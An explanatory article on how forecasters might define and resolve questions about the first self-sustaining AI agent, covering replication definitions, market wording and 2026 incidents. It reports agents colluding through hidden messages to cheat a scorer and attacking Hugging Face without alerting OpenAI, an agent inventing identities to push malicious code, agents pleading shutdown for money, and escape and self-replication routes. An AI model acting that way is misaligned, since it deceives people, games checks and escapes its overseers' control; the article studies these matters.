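# Forecasting the first confirmed self-sustaining AI agent in the wild

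## What is being forecast, and how an event becomes a question

A self-sustaining agent is an AI system that keeps itself running by obtaining its own computing power or money, without relying on a human sponsor. "Agent" here means a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to a program that lets it browse the web, run code, send messages and make payments. Ordinary agents stop when their owners stop paying. Safety researchers have studied self-sustaining agents since at least 2023, mainly because no one may be able to shut them down. Forecasters have tried to predict when the first one will appear in the wild, meaning on real, internet-connected systems outside a laboratory test or closed experiment.

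In a hypothetical case, a programmer in Lisbon sets up such an agent, gives it $200 in cryptocurrency, tells it to stay online, and then loses interest. The agent rents a small server for $2 a day and pays $6 a day for access to a language model that runs in a large company's data centre. It takes small freelance jobs, captioning product photos and repairing broken spreadsheets, which at first bring in $3 a day. It is losing $5 a day, so its runway, the time it can continue on its present balance, is forty days. By the fourth week it has found work that pays $9 a day, and the balance begins to rise. In the third month the server company notices odd traffic and closes the account, but the agent has already rented a second server from another firm and copied across its instructions, memory files and wallet keys, so it resumes work within the hour.

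Most readers would agree that this agent sustains itself, but small changes to the story would make that much less clear. The programmer might still log in on Sundays to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. If the agent had started with a gift of $20,000, it could have lost $5 a day for almost eleven years. If the server company had never noticed the agent, no one would know whether it could survive an eviction. And if the programmer really has forgotten the agent, it is unclear who would report that it exists.

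### The idea since 2023

The technical version of the idea comes from METR, a non-profit (formerly ARC Evals) that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) named it autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things on its own. The first is to make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime, and the second is to turn money or other resources into more computing power. The third is to install its own model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) and scaffold (the program, instructions and memory files around the model) on new systems, and to improve itself. The fourth is to recognise that a strategy has failed and adopt another.

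Kinniment and colleagues deliberately did not require a system to be able to steal its own weights or break out of its developer's control. Weights can leak, or people can steal them, and METR wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk in that case. This matters for forecasting because a self-sustaining agent need not have escaped. Someone may launch it on purpose, as the programmer in Lisbon did.

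METR then built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and tested them on 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack on a consenting student. The tasks were meant to be easier than ARA itself, but the agents completed only the easiest. In the phishing run, the agent researched a different person with the same name as its target. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but that the tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models.

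*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes Anthropic's version of the concept as putting more weight on attack, with exploiting security holes and deceiving people included alongside gathering resources and surviving without human help. METR returned to the subject in 2024 with what it called the rogue replication threat model, which concerns a population of agents outside human control that acquires computing power, grows, and evades attempts to shut it down.

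### Four properties and the tests they yield

The fullest definition so far is from April 2026. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that can plan and act through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. They give it four properties:

- Operational independence: it performs tasks, including running programs and dealing with online services, without real-time human oversight.
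- Resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough resources to keep going "without a fixed human sponsor".
- Persistence: it can migrate, replicate or restart itself on other infrastructure, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing as its surroundings change.

In a forecasting question, operational independence is the test of autonomy. It sets how much a person may do for the agent before the agent stops counting. "Real-time" is a loose standard, because the Sunday visits from Lisbon are not real-time oversight, yet without them the agent might lose its accounts within weeks.

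Resource autonomy gives the test of funding, which Qu and colleagues write as a break-even condition:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The left side of the condition is expected revenue over a chosen period, and the right side is the total cost of running the model, tools and outside services, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. The Lisbon agent earns $9 a day against $8 in other costs, so it passes if fees and failed attempts together cost less than $1 a day. The condition is hard to apply for two reasons. Observers can see payments but not expectations, so a question has to name a period over which to add the payments up. Also, an agent that runs on stolen machines may have no bills, in which case it breaks even with no income.

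From the third property comes the test of persistence. Qu and colleagues treat it as a race, which the agent wins when new working copies come online faster than others remove them:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

If nobody is trying to remove an agent, it needs to make only one spare copy to replicate faster than it is removed. A forecasting question must therefore require a minimum survival time, evidence that the agent survived a real attempt to stop it, or both.

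Adaptive capability hardly needs a separate test. An agent that keeps earning and relocating while prices and platform rules change has adapted somehow. Outsiders would see that result, though they would struggle to see the agent revising its own strategies.

Qu and colleagues divide self-sovereignty into four levels. At Level 1 a sponsor pays for everything, at Level 2 the agent pays its own costs but depends on one host, at Level 3 it survives by replicating, and at Level 4 it also adapts. A forecasting question has to specify the lowest level that counts, and choosing Level 2 will produce much earlier dates than choosing Level 4.

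The 2026 definition also differs from ARA over what the agent has to carry with it. ARA includes installing one's own weights. Qu and colleagues count payments for a model hosted elsewhere among the agent's ordinary costs, and in their account a new copy receives keys, policies and memory. An agent that moves only its scaffold is a scaffold-only replicator, and one that also copies or re-downloads its weights is a weight-carrying replicator. Carrying weights means moving much more data. Security experts said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that hundreds of gigabytes crossing a monitored company network would probably attract attention. The Lisbon agent is scaffold-only, and it meets the 2026 definition fairly well but falls short of the 2023 one.

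A definition can be true of something that no one has ever found. A forecasting question cannot work that way, so it needs a fourth test, confirmation: evidence that others can check, from a source that the question accepts. This changes the number a forecaster should give. Leaving mistaken confirmations aside,

$$P(\text{YES}) = P(\text{event}) \times P(\text{confirmed in time} \mid \text{event})$$

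Someone who thinks the event is 40% likely by the deadline, and that it would have a 50% chance of being confirmed by then if it happened, should forecast 20%. Two people who agree on how likely the event is can still give very different forecasts if one of them expects such agents to hide well.

### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question might be titled "Will a self-sustaining AI agent operate in the wild before 2029?" Most people read only the title, but the outcome is decided by the resolution criteria, the written conditions for YES or NO. These might require thirty consecutive days in which the agent paid its costs from its own income, and a report from a specified kind of source. In the fine print below the criteria, the question's author tries to settle awkward cases in advance, such as whether the opening $200 counts as sponsorship, or whether an agent qualifies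 if its owner could switch it off but chooses not to.

A question's deadline can apply to the event alone or also to the report that confirms it. Suppose the Lisbon agent completes its thirty days in November 2028 and a security firm publishes the records in March 2029. The answer is YES if the criteria require only that the event happen before 2029, but NO if they also require the report by then.

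A resolver, who may be the question's author, the platform's staff or a panel, then decides the outcome by checking the available evidence against the criteria. If no such agent has been reported by the deadline, the resolver usually rules NO, although one may have existed undetected. If the wording proves unworkable or rests on a false assumption, the resolver can annul the question, which means the platform cancels it, scores nobody and returns any stakes. Annulment is fair to the forecasters, but it also loses whatever people might have learned from the forecast.

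Forecasting platforms differ in how people make forecasts and who decides the outcome. On Metaculus, users state probabilities and earn points for accuracy. The site combines their forecasts into a community prediction, which for yes-or-no questions is a median weighted toward recent forecasts, and its staff normally resolve the questions. On Manifold, users bet play money on an outcome, and the price moves with the bets. The person who wrote the question usually decides it, which makes questions quick to create, but the care put into them varies. Real-money markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket sell contracts that pay a dollar if the answer is YES, so a price of 12 cents implies roughly a 12% chance. Kalshi decides outcomes itself under its contract terms, while Polymarket has sent disputed outcomes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token.

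Traders can make money by correcting a bad price, but they have less incentive to do so when the deadline is far off. Suppose YES trades at 10 cents on a question that closes in four years, and a trader believes the chance is 5%. The trader can buy NO for 90 cents and expect 95 cents back on average. That is a gain of under 6% over four years, and a savings account may well pay more. Unless the market pays interest on stakes, YES can stay at 10 cents even when traders believe it is worth 5.

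### What a model can do and what has happened

Much of the published evidence bears on capability questions, which concern what a model can do in a test. The question above is an event question. It concerns what some system has actually done in the world, so it calls for different evidence.

In METR's 2023 experiment, the human overseers intervened in ways that are sound practice for a capability question, but any one of these interventions would disqualify the run as an event. When a model refused a task, they rewrote the refusal as agreement and let the run continue, because they wanted to measure ability rather than inclination. They also intercepted the phishing emails and played the student's part.

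The same gap appears in the argument over a newer test. Nolan (2026) reported, in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, that Anthropic planted an AI worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, on a simulated network of eight machines. One open-weight model (a model whose weights anyone can download) reached all eight in four of five trials. The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. These objections weaken the test as evidence of capability, but it is still some evidence. The test would not count toward an event question even without these objections, because the network was simulated.

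A forecaster has to estimate how many people will try to set up a self-sustaining agent as well as how good the models will be, because capability alone doesn't determine when the event will happen. A capable model may never sustain itself if nobody starts it and its training keeps it from starting on its own. A fairly weak agent might sustain itself first by finding one narrow line of work that pays, as Qu and colleagues argue in reply to those who think self-funding is too hard.

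As of 5 December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a self-sustaining agent in the wild. Qu and colleagues wrote in April of the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents, and there have been two kinds of near miss since then.

The first sort is the breakout. In July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an AI system trained to probe for digital weaknesses got loose and hacked another company. The victim was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, took the attack as a sign that an AI escape "could be on the horizon". In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems have broken into other people's computers and out of their own confinement, but that full escape remains hypothetical. Breaking out does not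 by itself pass the funding test, because the developer is still the sponsor as long as its machines run the model.

Whether an AI chose to escape has little bearing here. The Lisbon agent stays online because it was instructed to, and it would pass or fail the same tests if it had reasons of its own. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a cyber security expert objected that failed containment does not show an AI choosing to escape, which is a fair complaint about the word "rogue".

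The other near misses are agents looking for money. In September 2026, *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) described agents that begged strangers for $20 and said they would face shutdown without it. That month, the philosopher Henry Shevlin received an email from an agent "about 12 days old" seeking freelance work to cover its token budget, the allowance of model use that keeps it running. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) hired one of these agents, which people had set up to run independently and take commissions on the iLands platform. The $8 was real income and would have covered exactly one day of the Lisbon agent's running costs.

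## The published questions and what their wording counts

The published question closest to this subject is Metaculus' *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet*, which concerns an AI that copies itself "like a computer virus" before 2030. The question is about spreading and has no condition about money. In Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, users bet on the same text, and the market resolves the same way as the Metaculus question.

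### Fifty devices before 2030

The question, as Manifold reproduces it, resolves YES if credible sources report that a system based on a large language model or another foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) has copied itself onto 50 or more devices. That threshold is high for an experiment but very low for malware. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems (Halstead and Righetti, 2026, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*).

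The fifty-copy threshold rules out the Lisbon agent, which has only ever had two servers. A worm that reaches fifty office computers and disappears within hours would count, because the criteria set no minimum survival time and do not require the copies to run at once. It is also unclear whether an agent that copies its scaffold but not its weights would qualify, because the main condition refers to a "system" while an example in the fine print mentions weights.

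Under the autonomy clause, replication "must not rely on continued human control", but people may still play a part. A victim can click on a malicious link and let the agent in, and the agent can send data back to whoever launched it. A system fails the test if, after its escape or release, it needs a deliberate signal from a human operator to keep copying itself. The clause covers only the copying, so a worm would probably still count if a criminal gang paid every month for the language model behind it.

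Accidental and deliberate releases both qualify, so the resolver does not have to determine motive. A model that escaped from a laboratory would count, as would one released by a vandal.

At least one of the copies must be "live" and must copy itself in turn. Without this clause, the answer would be YES if a single machine sent its weights to fifty others, even if those weights were never used. But the clause requires only one copy to make another. If the original makes 49 copies and one of those makes the fiftieth, the other 49 can all go unused.

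The last clause concerns ownership. At least ten of the infected devices must belong to a different person or company, and the worked example in the fine print shows what "different" means. If 41 of exactly 50 devices belong to one company, the event does not count; one more infected device outside that company would be enough. Writing $n$ for the number of infected devices and $m$ for the number that belong to the largest single owner, the test is

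$$n \geq 50 \quad \text{and} \quad n - m \geq 10$$

A worm that spread to 5,000 computers at one bank but no further would therefore not qualify. The clause is meant to enforce the words "open internet" in the title, and it excludes most laboratory tests, including Anthropic's worm on eight simulated machines. It does not require the owners to object, so ten volunteers with laptops might satisfy it.

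The criteria do not list any credible sources, so Metaculus staff decide which sources are credible. The deadline applies to the event, since the answer is NO if no such event "occurs before January 1, 2030".

### Other people's computers

Two Manifold users wrote earlier questions with much lower thresholds, and the outcome of both depends on the wishes of the new machine's owner. Pfau's question, *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?*, resolves to a year. "User" means the user of the newly infected hardware, so it does not matter whether the person who started the AI approved.

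Pfau would count either of two events. In the first, a malicious actor designs a virus with a neural network as a component, and it spreads across people's hardware. The wording does not require a language model, so an ordinary virus that carried a small image-recognition network could qualify. In the second, an AI "unboxes", or breaks out of its confinement, and spreads to gain computing resources or to avoid being turned off. This is closer to a self-sustaining agent than anything in the 50-device question, but the resolver must work out what the AI was trying to do. The evidence must be "compelling (to me)", so Pfau decides whether it is sufficient. A controlled demonstration of a virus does not count, because the people whose machines it infects have agreed to it.

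Mizrahi's question, Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?*, required a chain of three computers,

$$X_1 \rightarrow X_2 \rightarrow X_3$$

where the AI software on each machine deploys the AI software on the next, against the will of the next machine's owner. Three is the smallest number that shows a copy making a copy, so the chain does the same work as the "live" clause in the 50-device question. Mizrahi added that the AI must be able to write code and execute commands and must use those abilities to spread. It also had to be in charge of the malware tools. An ordinary virus with a language model riding along inside it would fail.

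Traders soon asked whether it would count if the infected computers ran only simple software that queried an AI hosted elsewhere for directions. Mizrahi said no, because the question was about the AI itself running on several independent machines, which makes it harder to shut down. Only an AI that copied its own weights to other machines could have produced a YES. Another reason Mizrahi excluded AI-controlled networks of hijacked computers was that outsiders can hardly tell one from a "dude who uses AI to automate a botnet".

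On Pfau's market, a commenter called the same case ambiguous because the virus replicates while the language model stays where it is. Someone, apparently Pfau, took the comment to be about stealing a company's model parameters and replied that such a theft would not qualify, which left the commenter's case unresolved.

Both questions treat an agent that steals computing power very differently from one that buys it. The Lisbon agent rents its servers from willing companies, so it could hardly meet a test that depends on the servers' owners being unwilling, no matter how long it ran or how many servers it rented.

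### Questions that turn on an announcement or a test

Some questions concern capability, so they can resolve YES without any agent operating in the wild. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview that models might become able to "replicate and survive in the wild" sometime from 2025 to 2028. In response, Dhanani wrote the Manifold question *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates*. It resolves YES if Amodei, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta publicly claims that AI models have sufficiently met the condition.

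Counting only claims by named parties makes the question easier to resolve but less accurate. A real agent surviving on rented servers would not count until one of those parties made the claim, and a finding by Google or an independent tester such as METR would not count. One trader wrote that the chance of Amodei making the claim was the only reason not to bet the market down to zero. Companies have little incentive to announce such an agent, but a chief executive might let it slip in an interview.

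Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) is also about capability. It opened in September 2024 and can stay open until the end of 2065. Its median date was 5 November 2026 when only two people had forecast on it, so we can conclude little from that date having passed.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict and surveys experts and skilled forecasters, used a question with a better evidence rule. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the 2023 project in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. It had 22 participants, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed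 dangerous capabilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown.

This question requires a result from an outside tester, which is harder to fudge than a claim in an interview. "Avoiding shutdown" also comes close to a persistence test, though it could mean keeping spare copies at several cloud companies or hiding inside a secured computing cluster, which is far harder. Still, the answer would settle little of the larger argument. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that it would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

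### Questions about harm and disobedience

A third family of questions asks about harm, so it would miss a self-sustaining agent that ran for years without hurting anyone. One of these is vluzko's Manifold question, *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?*, which resolves YES if a major AI that nobody trained to cause harm causes or attempts significant harm, and this becomes public. In vluzko's examples, a computer assistant that installs a rootkit (deeply hidden software that is hard to remove) to switch itself back on would count, as would a chatbot that blackmails its users. A system that a graduate student deliberately trained to break out of test environments would not count, even if it later broke out of a commercial cloud service, because the question is about harmful goals that arise spontaneously. OpenAI's July breakout is an awkward case because the system involved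 had roughly the same kind of training as the student's.

"Major" means close to the state of the art, which would exclude many small open-weight models, even though an agent could copy those between machines most easily. vluzko also reserves the right to resolve the question on private information if the law allows it, which is odd for a question about a public incident.

Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires more than $100 million in damage during 2026, documented by 31 December 2026. It is unusual in naming its evidence, which includes two AI incident databases, court documents, regulatory filings and major news outlets. The answer is NO if people misused the system or if it was operating as designed, which arguably describes an agent that supports itself because its owner told it to. A runaway trading program could lose $100 million in an afternoon without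 leaving its owner's computers, though one trader found it hard to imagine damage on that scale from a system that could not also "root itself permanently in some unsecured servers".

Another Forecasting Research Institute question, posted on Manifold as *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, covers more of what a self-sustaining agent would do. Its list of "power-seeking behaviors" includes requisitioning a large amount of computing power, opening or taking over a bank account or crypto wallet, and taking steps to propagate. Any one of these is enough, so opening a wallet counts even if it stays empty. But the question resolves YES only if credible sources report that developers responded by trying to disable or destroy a system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop. If no developer noticed the agent, the answer would stay NO. The attempt does not have to succeed,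 so an agent that nobody could remove would still count.

Other questions require only an intrusion, so an agent could satisfy them while still depending entirely on its sponsor for money. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* is about an AI that gets into another computer system without human guidance. Its title gives a 2033 deadline, but the market closes in 2030 to match the closing date of a Metaculus original. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* is about a deployed system that causes a major breach without direct human intent, and it runs to the end of 2045.

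In 2025, Halstead and Righetti ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on a similar but different question. Respondents estimated the damage from worms that people launch after AI has helped them write the attack code. Such a worm spreads by itself, as worms did long before language models, and need not contain any AI.

### Escape and income in the newer questions

Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027* (2026) is about whether the "swarm" in the July 2026 breakout from what Kellman and Bahr (2026) called OpenAI's "test corral" took any of the company's model weights. Here the deadline applies to the confirmation, so a forecaster has to allow for a theft that comes to light only in 2027. A YES would show that weights had left the company, but not that anyone, or anything, had then run them.

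Manifold's February market *Will a clawdbot have been proven to have exfiltrated without help* (2026) has broader criteria than its title suggests. Clawdbot is the former name of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that people run on their own computers. The title continues "from its human to another host", which suggests that the agent must move itself to another machine. The criteria only require it to send *data* to a remote machine without a person's instruction or approval at the time. An agent that leaked a password file but stayed on its original machine would count, and so would a proof of concept by a security researcher.

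Several of the traders were AI agents with Manifold accounts. They pointed to a malicious add-on called "What Would Elon Do?", which sent users' secret keys to a private server, and argued that published security research already met the standard. The price still stayed between roughly 50% and 67%. One agent attributed the remaining doubt to uncertainty about how the market's creator would interpret the criteria, which seems right, since the research was public.

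Claudius Maximus, an AI agent that trades in prediction markets under the account name Terminator2, also creates them. One of its markets is on whether Terminator2 will exfiltrate itself from its cloud server before 2027. As the market's creator, the agent may end up deciding how it resolves.

Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* has the most demanding income criteria. The AI must start with an internet connection and no more than $100, receive an instruction as abstract as "go and earn money", and earn over $10,000 without direct human intervention. Trading and gambling do not count, because if enough people set agents to bet at random, one agent will get rich by luck. In the comments, the creator also ruled out theft, but agreed that the AI could hire people and that a human could perform acts the law reserves for humans, such as signing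 contracts.

The criteria measure earnings and do not mention the cost of running the AI. An agent might therefore qualify by taking in $10,000 even if its owner spent $15,000 on the model behind it, although a strict reading of the ban on "additional resources" could rule that out. The Lisbon agent does not qualify because its starting gift of $200 was too large. Even with a smaller gift, it would need more than three years to take in $10,000 at $9 a day.

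Manifold's *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio* requires far less. The agent must choose its own bets and earn a return of more than 10% by the end of 2026, on at least ten markets and with a public record. It can use Manifold's play money, so it could pass without earning anything that would pay for a server.

The title closest to self-funding is "Economically-self-sufficient AI agent bets", a Manifold market by the user Interrobang that had seven traders in June 2026. As of early December 2026, the real-money platforms Kalshi and Polymarket seem to have had no contract on a self-funding, escaped or unremovable agent.

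### Funding and survival are missing

None of these questions, except possibly Interrobang's market, requires an agent to cover its own costs or to survive for a stated time. A dash in the table means that the wording described above contains no such test.

| Question | Autonomy | Funding | Persistence | Evidence | Deadline | Resolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication onto 50 devices | No continued human control of the copying | — | One copy must copy itself again | Credible sources | Before 1 January 2030 | Metaculus; Manifold follows |
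| New hardware against its user's intent | Malicious design allowed, or the AI breaks out | — | Spread to new hardware | Compelling to Pfau | None; the answer is a year | Pfau, on Manifold |
| Chain of three computers | AI directs the malware | — | A copy makes a copy | Direct observation or overwhelming evidence | Before 2025 | Mizrahi, on Manifold |
| "Replicate and survive in the wild" | Capability only | — | Ability to survive, no period given | Claim by Amodei, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta | End of 2025 | Dhanani, on Manifold |
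| First model capable of self-replication | "Autonomous" capability | — | — | — | Closes end of 2065 | Metaculus |
| Dangerous capabilities found by testers | Ability to replicate autonomously | — | Ability to avoid shutdown | Finding by METR or a similar group | By 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute, in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Public "rogue AI" incident | Harm that nobody trained for | — | — | Public knowledge, or private if lawful | 2029 | vluzko, on Manifold |
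| Loss of control, over $100 million | Outside developers' intent or oversight | — | — | Incident databases, courts, filings, major news | 31 December 2026 | Creator, on Manifold |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI | One listed behaviour, done autonomously | Taking computing power or a wallet is one option | Propagation is one option | Credible sources | 2050 | Creator, on Manifold |
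| Unauthorised access to a computer | No human guidance | — | — | A report | 2033 in title, 2030 on market | Creator, on Manifold |
| Access to restricted systems | No direct human intent to cause a major breach | — | — | — | End of 2045 | Creator or moderators, on Manifold |
| OpenAI weights taken in July 2026 | — | — | — | Confirmation | Before 2027 | Metaculus |
| OpenClaw exfiltration | No human instruction at the time | — | — | Security research, proof of concept allowed | 28 February 2026 | Creator, on Manifold |
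| Terminator2 leaves its server | — | — | — | — | Before 2027 | Claudius Maximus |
| $10,000 from a $100 start | No direct human intervention | Income, with no mention of running costs | — | Confirmation that the earner is an AI | 1 January 2026 | Creator, on Manifold |
| Profitable betting portfolio | Agent chooses its own bets | Return over 10%, play money allowed | — | Public track record | 31 December 2026 | Claudius Maximus, on Manifold |
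| Economically self-sufficient agent | — | Self-sufficiency, by its title | — | — | — | Interrobang |

The probability on the 50-device question is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of a self-sustaining agent, because either event can happen without the other. The Lisbon agent could cover its own costs for a decade without resolving the 50-device question or Pfau's, while a worm that took over sixty strangers' computers, made copies of its copies and stopped running within an hour could resolve both.

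### How the expired questions ended

Mizrahi's question resolved NO in early January 2025, after a correction to its closing date, which Mizrahi had first set a year too early. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* had a looser condition, since an attack only had to use a language model "in some important way" before 30 September 2024. It also resolved NO, against a community prediction of 35%. Neither result came with a detailed ruling, and both questions most likely resolved NO because nobody had reported a qualifying event. For Mizrahi's market, the lack of reports is weak evidence that no such event happened. A YES without direct observation required "overwhelming evidence", and a small chain of infected machines might have left very little.

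Dhanani's question would resolve to NO on 1 January 2026 unless one of the named parties had made a claim. The $10,000 question had the same deadline, and the OpenClaw market's deadline was the end of February.

The market on a profitable betting portfolio, by contrast, appears to have resolved YES. Claudius Maximus listed it as resolved by June 2026, with a final price of 94%, and it could not have resolved NO before its December deadline. Claudius Maximus had created the market and presumably resolved it, and had written in the description, "I am one such agent".

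## Autonomy: how much human involvement is allowed

People can be involved with an agent in five ways: they can launch it, set its goal, give it starting money or access, keep the ability to instruct it, and repair it when it fails. The Lisbon programmer launched the agent, set its goal and gave it starting money, and in one version of the story also came back on Sundays to get it past anti-bot puzzles.

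### Where to draw the line

Whoever writes a forecasting question can draw the line at any of these stages, and that choice determines whether a given agent passes or fails. The table shows how the Lisbon agent fares under a strict rule at each stage.

| Stage | Strict rule | Lisbon agent |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Nobody started it on purpose | Fails |
| Goal | Nobody told it to keep itself running | Fails |
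| Starting money or access | Nobody gave it money, accounts or a server | Fails because of the $200 |
| Instruction | Nobody is able to redirect it or switch it off | Fails if the programmer still has the passwords |
| Repair | Nobody fixes it when it fails | Passes, unless the Sunday visits continue |

A rule about human-set goals has to specify how detailed a goal it means. Every agent starts from some instruction, so banning all human goals would exclude every agent, while banning only human-chosen steps would exclude very few. In the security tests that Anthropic described in July 2026, for example, people told the model to find a hidden piece of information on another machine and left the method entirely to it.

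A rule on instruction can exclude any agent that a person is able to direct, or only an agent that a person actually directs. The Metaculus question on fifty devices uses the looser standard, since an agent fails only if it needs a human signal to keep copying itself. That standard is also easier to check, because login records can show whether the programmer gave the agent an order but not whether the programmer still has the password.

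Repair is easy to overlook because it happens rarely. When a company retires the model behind the Lisbon agent, either a person or the agent itself has to switch it to a new one. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reported that the testing company Irregular had seen agents switch models unprompted. If that becomes common, one of the more predictable reasons for human involvement will disappear.

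### The removal test

A single test can cover much of what these separate rules cover: would the agent continue if every human who knows of it stopped acting? The Lisbon agent passes if the programmer really has lost interest. If it depends on the Sunday visits, it fails, but perhaps only after several weeks, when a puzzle locks it out of an account it needs. The test must specify how long the agent has to continue, because almost any agent can run for another hour without help.

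The test covers only people who know of the agent because no agent could pass if everyone else stopped work too. Technicians at the server company, for example, keep the Lisbon agent running every day, but they do the same for every customer and have no idea that this one is a program. But the wording also covers people who know of the agent and are trying to remove it. Read literally, the test assumes that they stop work as well, so a notorious agent with a hundred engineers chasing it would pass more easily than an obscure one. The test should instead cover only people who knowingly help the agent.

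The test also gives the wrong answer when an agent hires people. Suppose the Lisbon agent pays a freelancer $5 to solve each puzzle, and the freelancer knows that the client is a bot. If the freelancer stops, the agent is stuck until it hires another one, who will also know. But a business can have employees and still be self-supporting. A better test would remove any particular helper and see whether the agent could find a replacement at a price it can afford. An agent that relies on the programmer's free Sundays would still fail, unless it could pay someone else to take over.

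Persuasion is harder to handle than hiring, particularly when it involves deceit. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on an agent that had tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. According to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, the agent invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who recognized the deception and refused. A maintainer who believed in those identities would not have known of the agent, so the removal test would have left their help in place. But the test would have counted a volunteer who knowingly gave the same help as someone the agent depended on. The test thus makes a deceitful agent look more independent than an honest one. That may be the right result, since people who have been fooled are not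 sponsors in any ordinary sense, but the resolver would have to find out what each helper knew.

Even a well-worded removal test measures only whether the agent depends on people, not whether they can control it. If the programmer in Lisbon could switch the agent off at any moment but never does, the agent still passes.

Nobody can run the test on the whole world, so a resolver would have to look for a case in which the helpers did stop, such as when an owner dies or a start-up closes and leaves its agents running. If no such case can be found, the criteria could require a period, say sixty days, in which no human logged in, paid a bill or changed the code.

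### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

Much of the reporting on AI incidents in 2026 used "rogue" for quite different things. Sourbut separates four of them. Breaking in means getting into someone else's system without permission, by technical means or trickery. Breaking out means getting past the limits that an AI's operators have set for it. Both have happened. Sourbut judges that the other two, full escape and insider infiltration, "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

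"Full escape" suggests a model running on machines its developer does not control, while "insider infiltration" suggests one that stays inside an organisation and works against it. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* describes "rogue deployments", in which a model runs without the developer's safeguards, and similarly distinguishes those on outside hardware from those hidden in the developer's own data centre.

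Of the four, only full escape would force an agent to support itself, because the agent would no longer be running on computers its developer pays for. An agent hidden in the developer's data centre might pass the removal test, since no human would know it was there, but the developer would still pay for its electricity.

Sourbut deliberately leaves the reasons AI systems go rogue out of the typology. This helps a resolver, who can usually establish where a model ran more easily than why it acted.

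### The OpenAI agents at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was both a break-out and a break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and then reconstructed the intrusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

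OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, about a third of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents were supposed to work alone, but roughly 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get around a check that OpenAI's scorer did not make.

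IST puts the intrusion at about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, citing Hugging Face's reconstruction. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-assisted monitoring system noticed it. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), other agents carried on inside OpenAI's network until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the unreleased model behind most of the activity.

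The agents did a great deal without human direction. OpenAI had set their original tasks, but many took up goals from other agents. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) noted that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. These agents would easily qualify as autonomous if autonomy meant only that no human chose the steps.

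The agents would still fail the removal test. If everyone at OpenAI had gone home on 8 July, the agents could have continued only until they used up their budgets, which for some would have taken several days. The model that chose their commands ran on OpenAI's machines, even though the commands themselves ran on other companies' machines. One agent did hand its notes to a successor with a much larger budget, which looks a little like an agent arranging its own survival, but OpenAI had launched the successor too and was paying for it.

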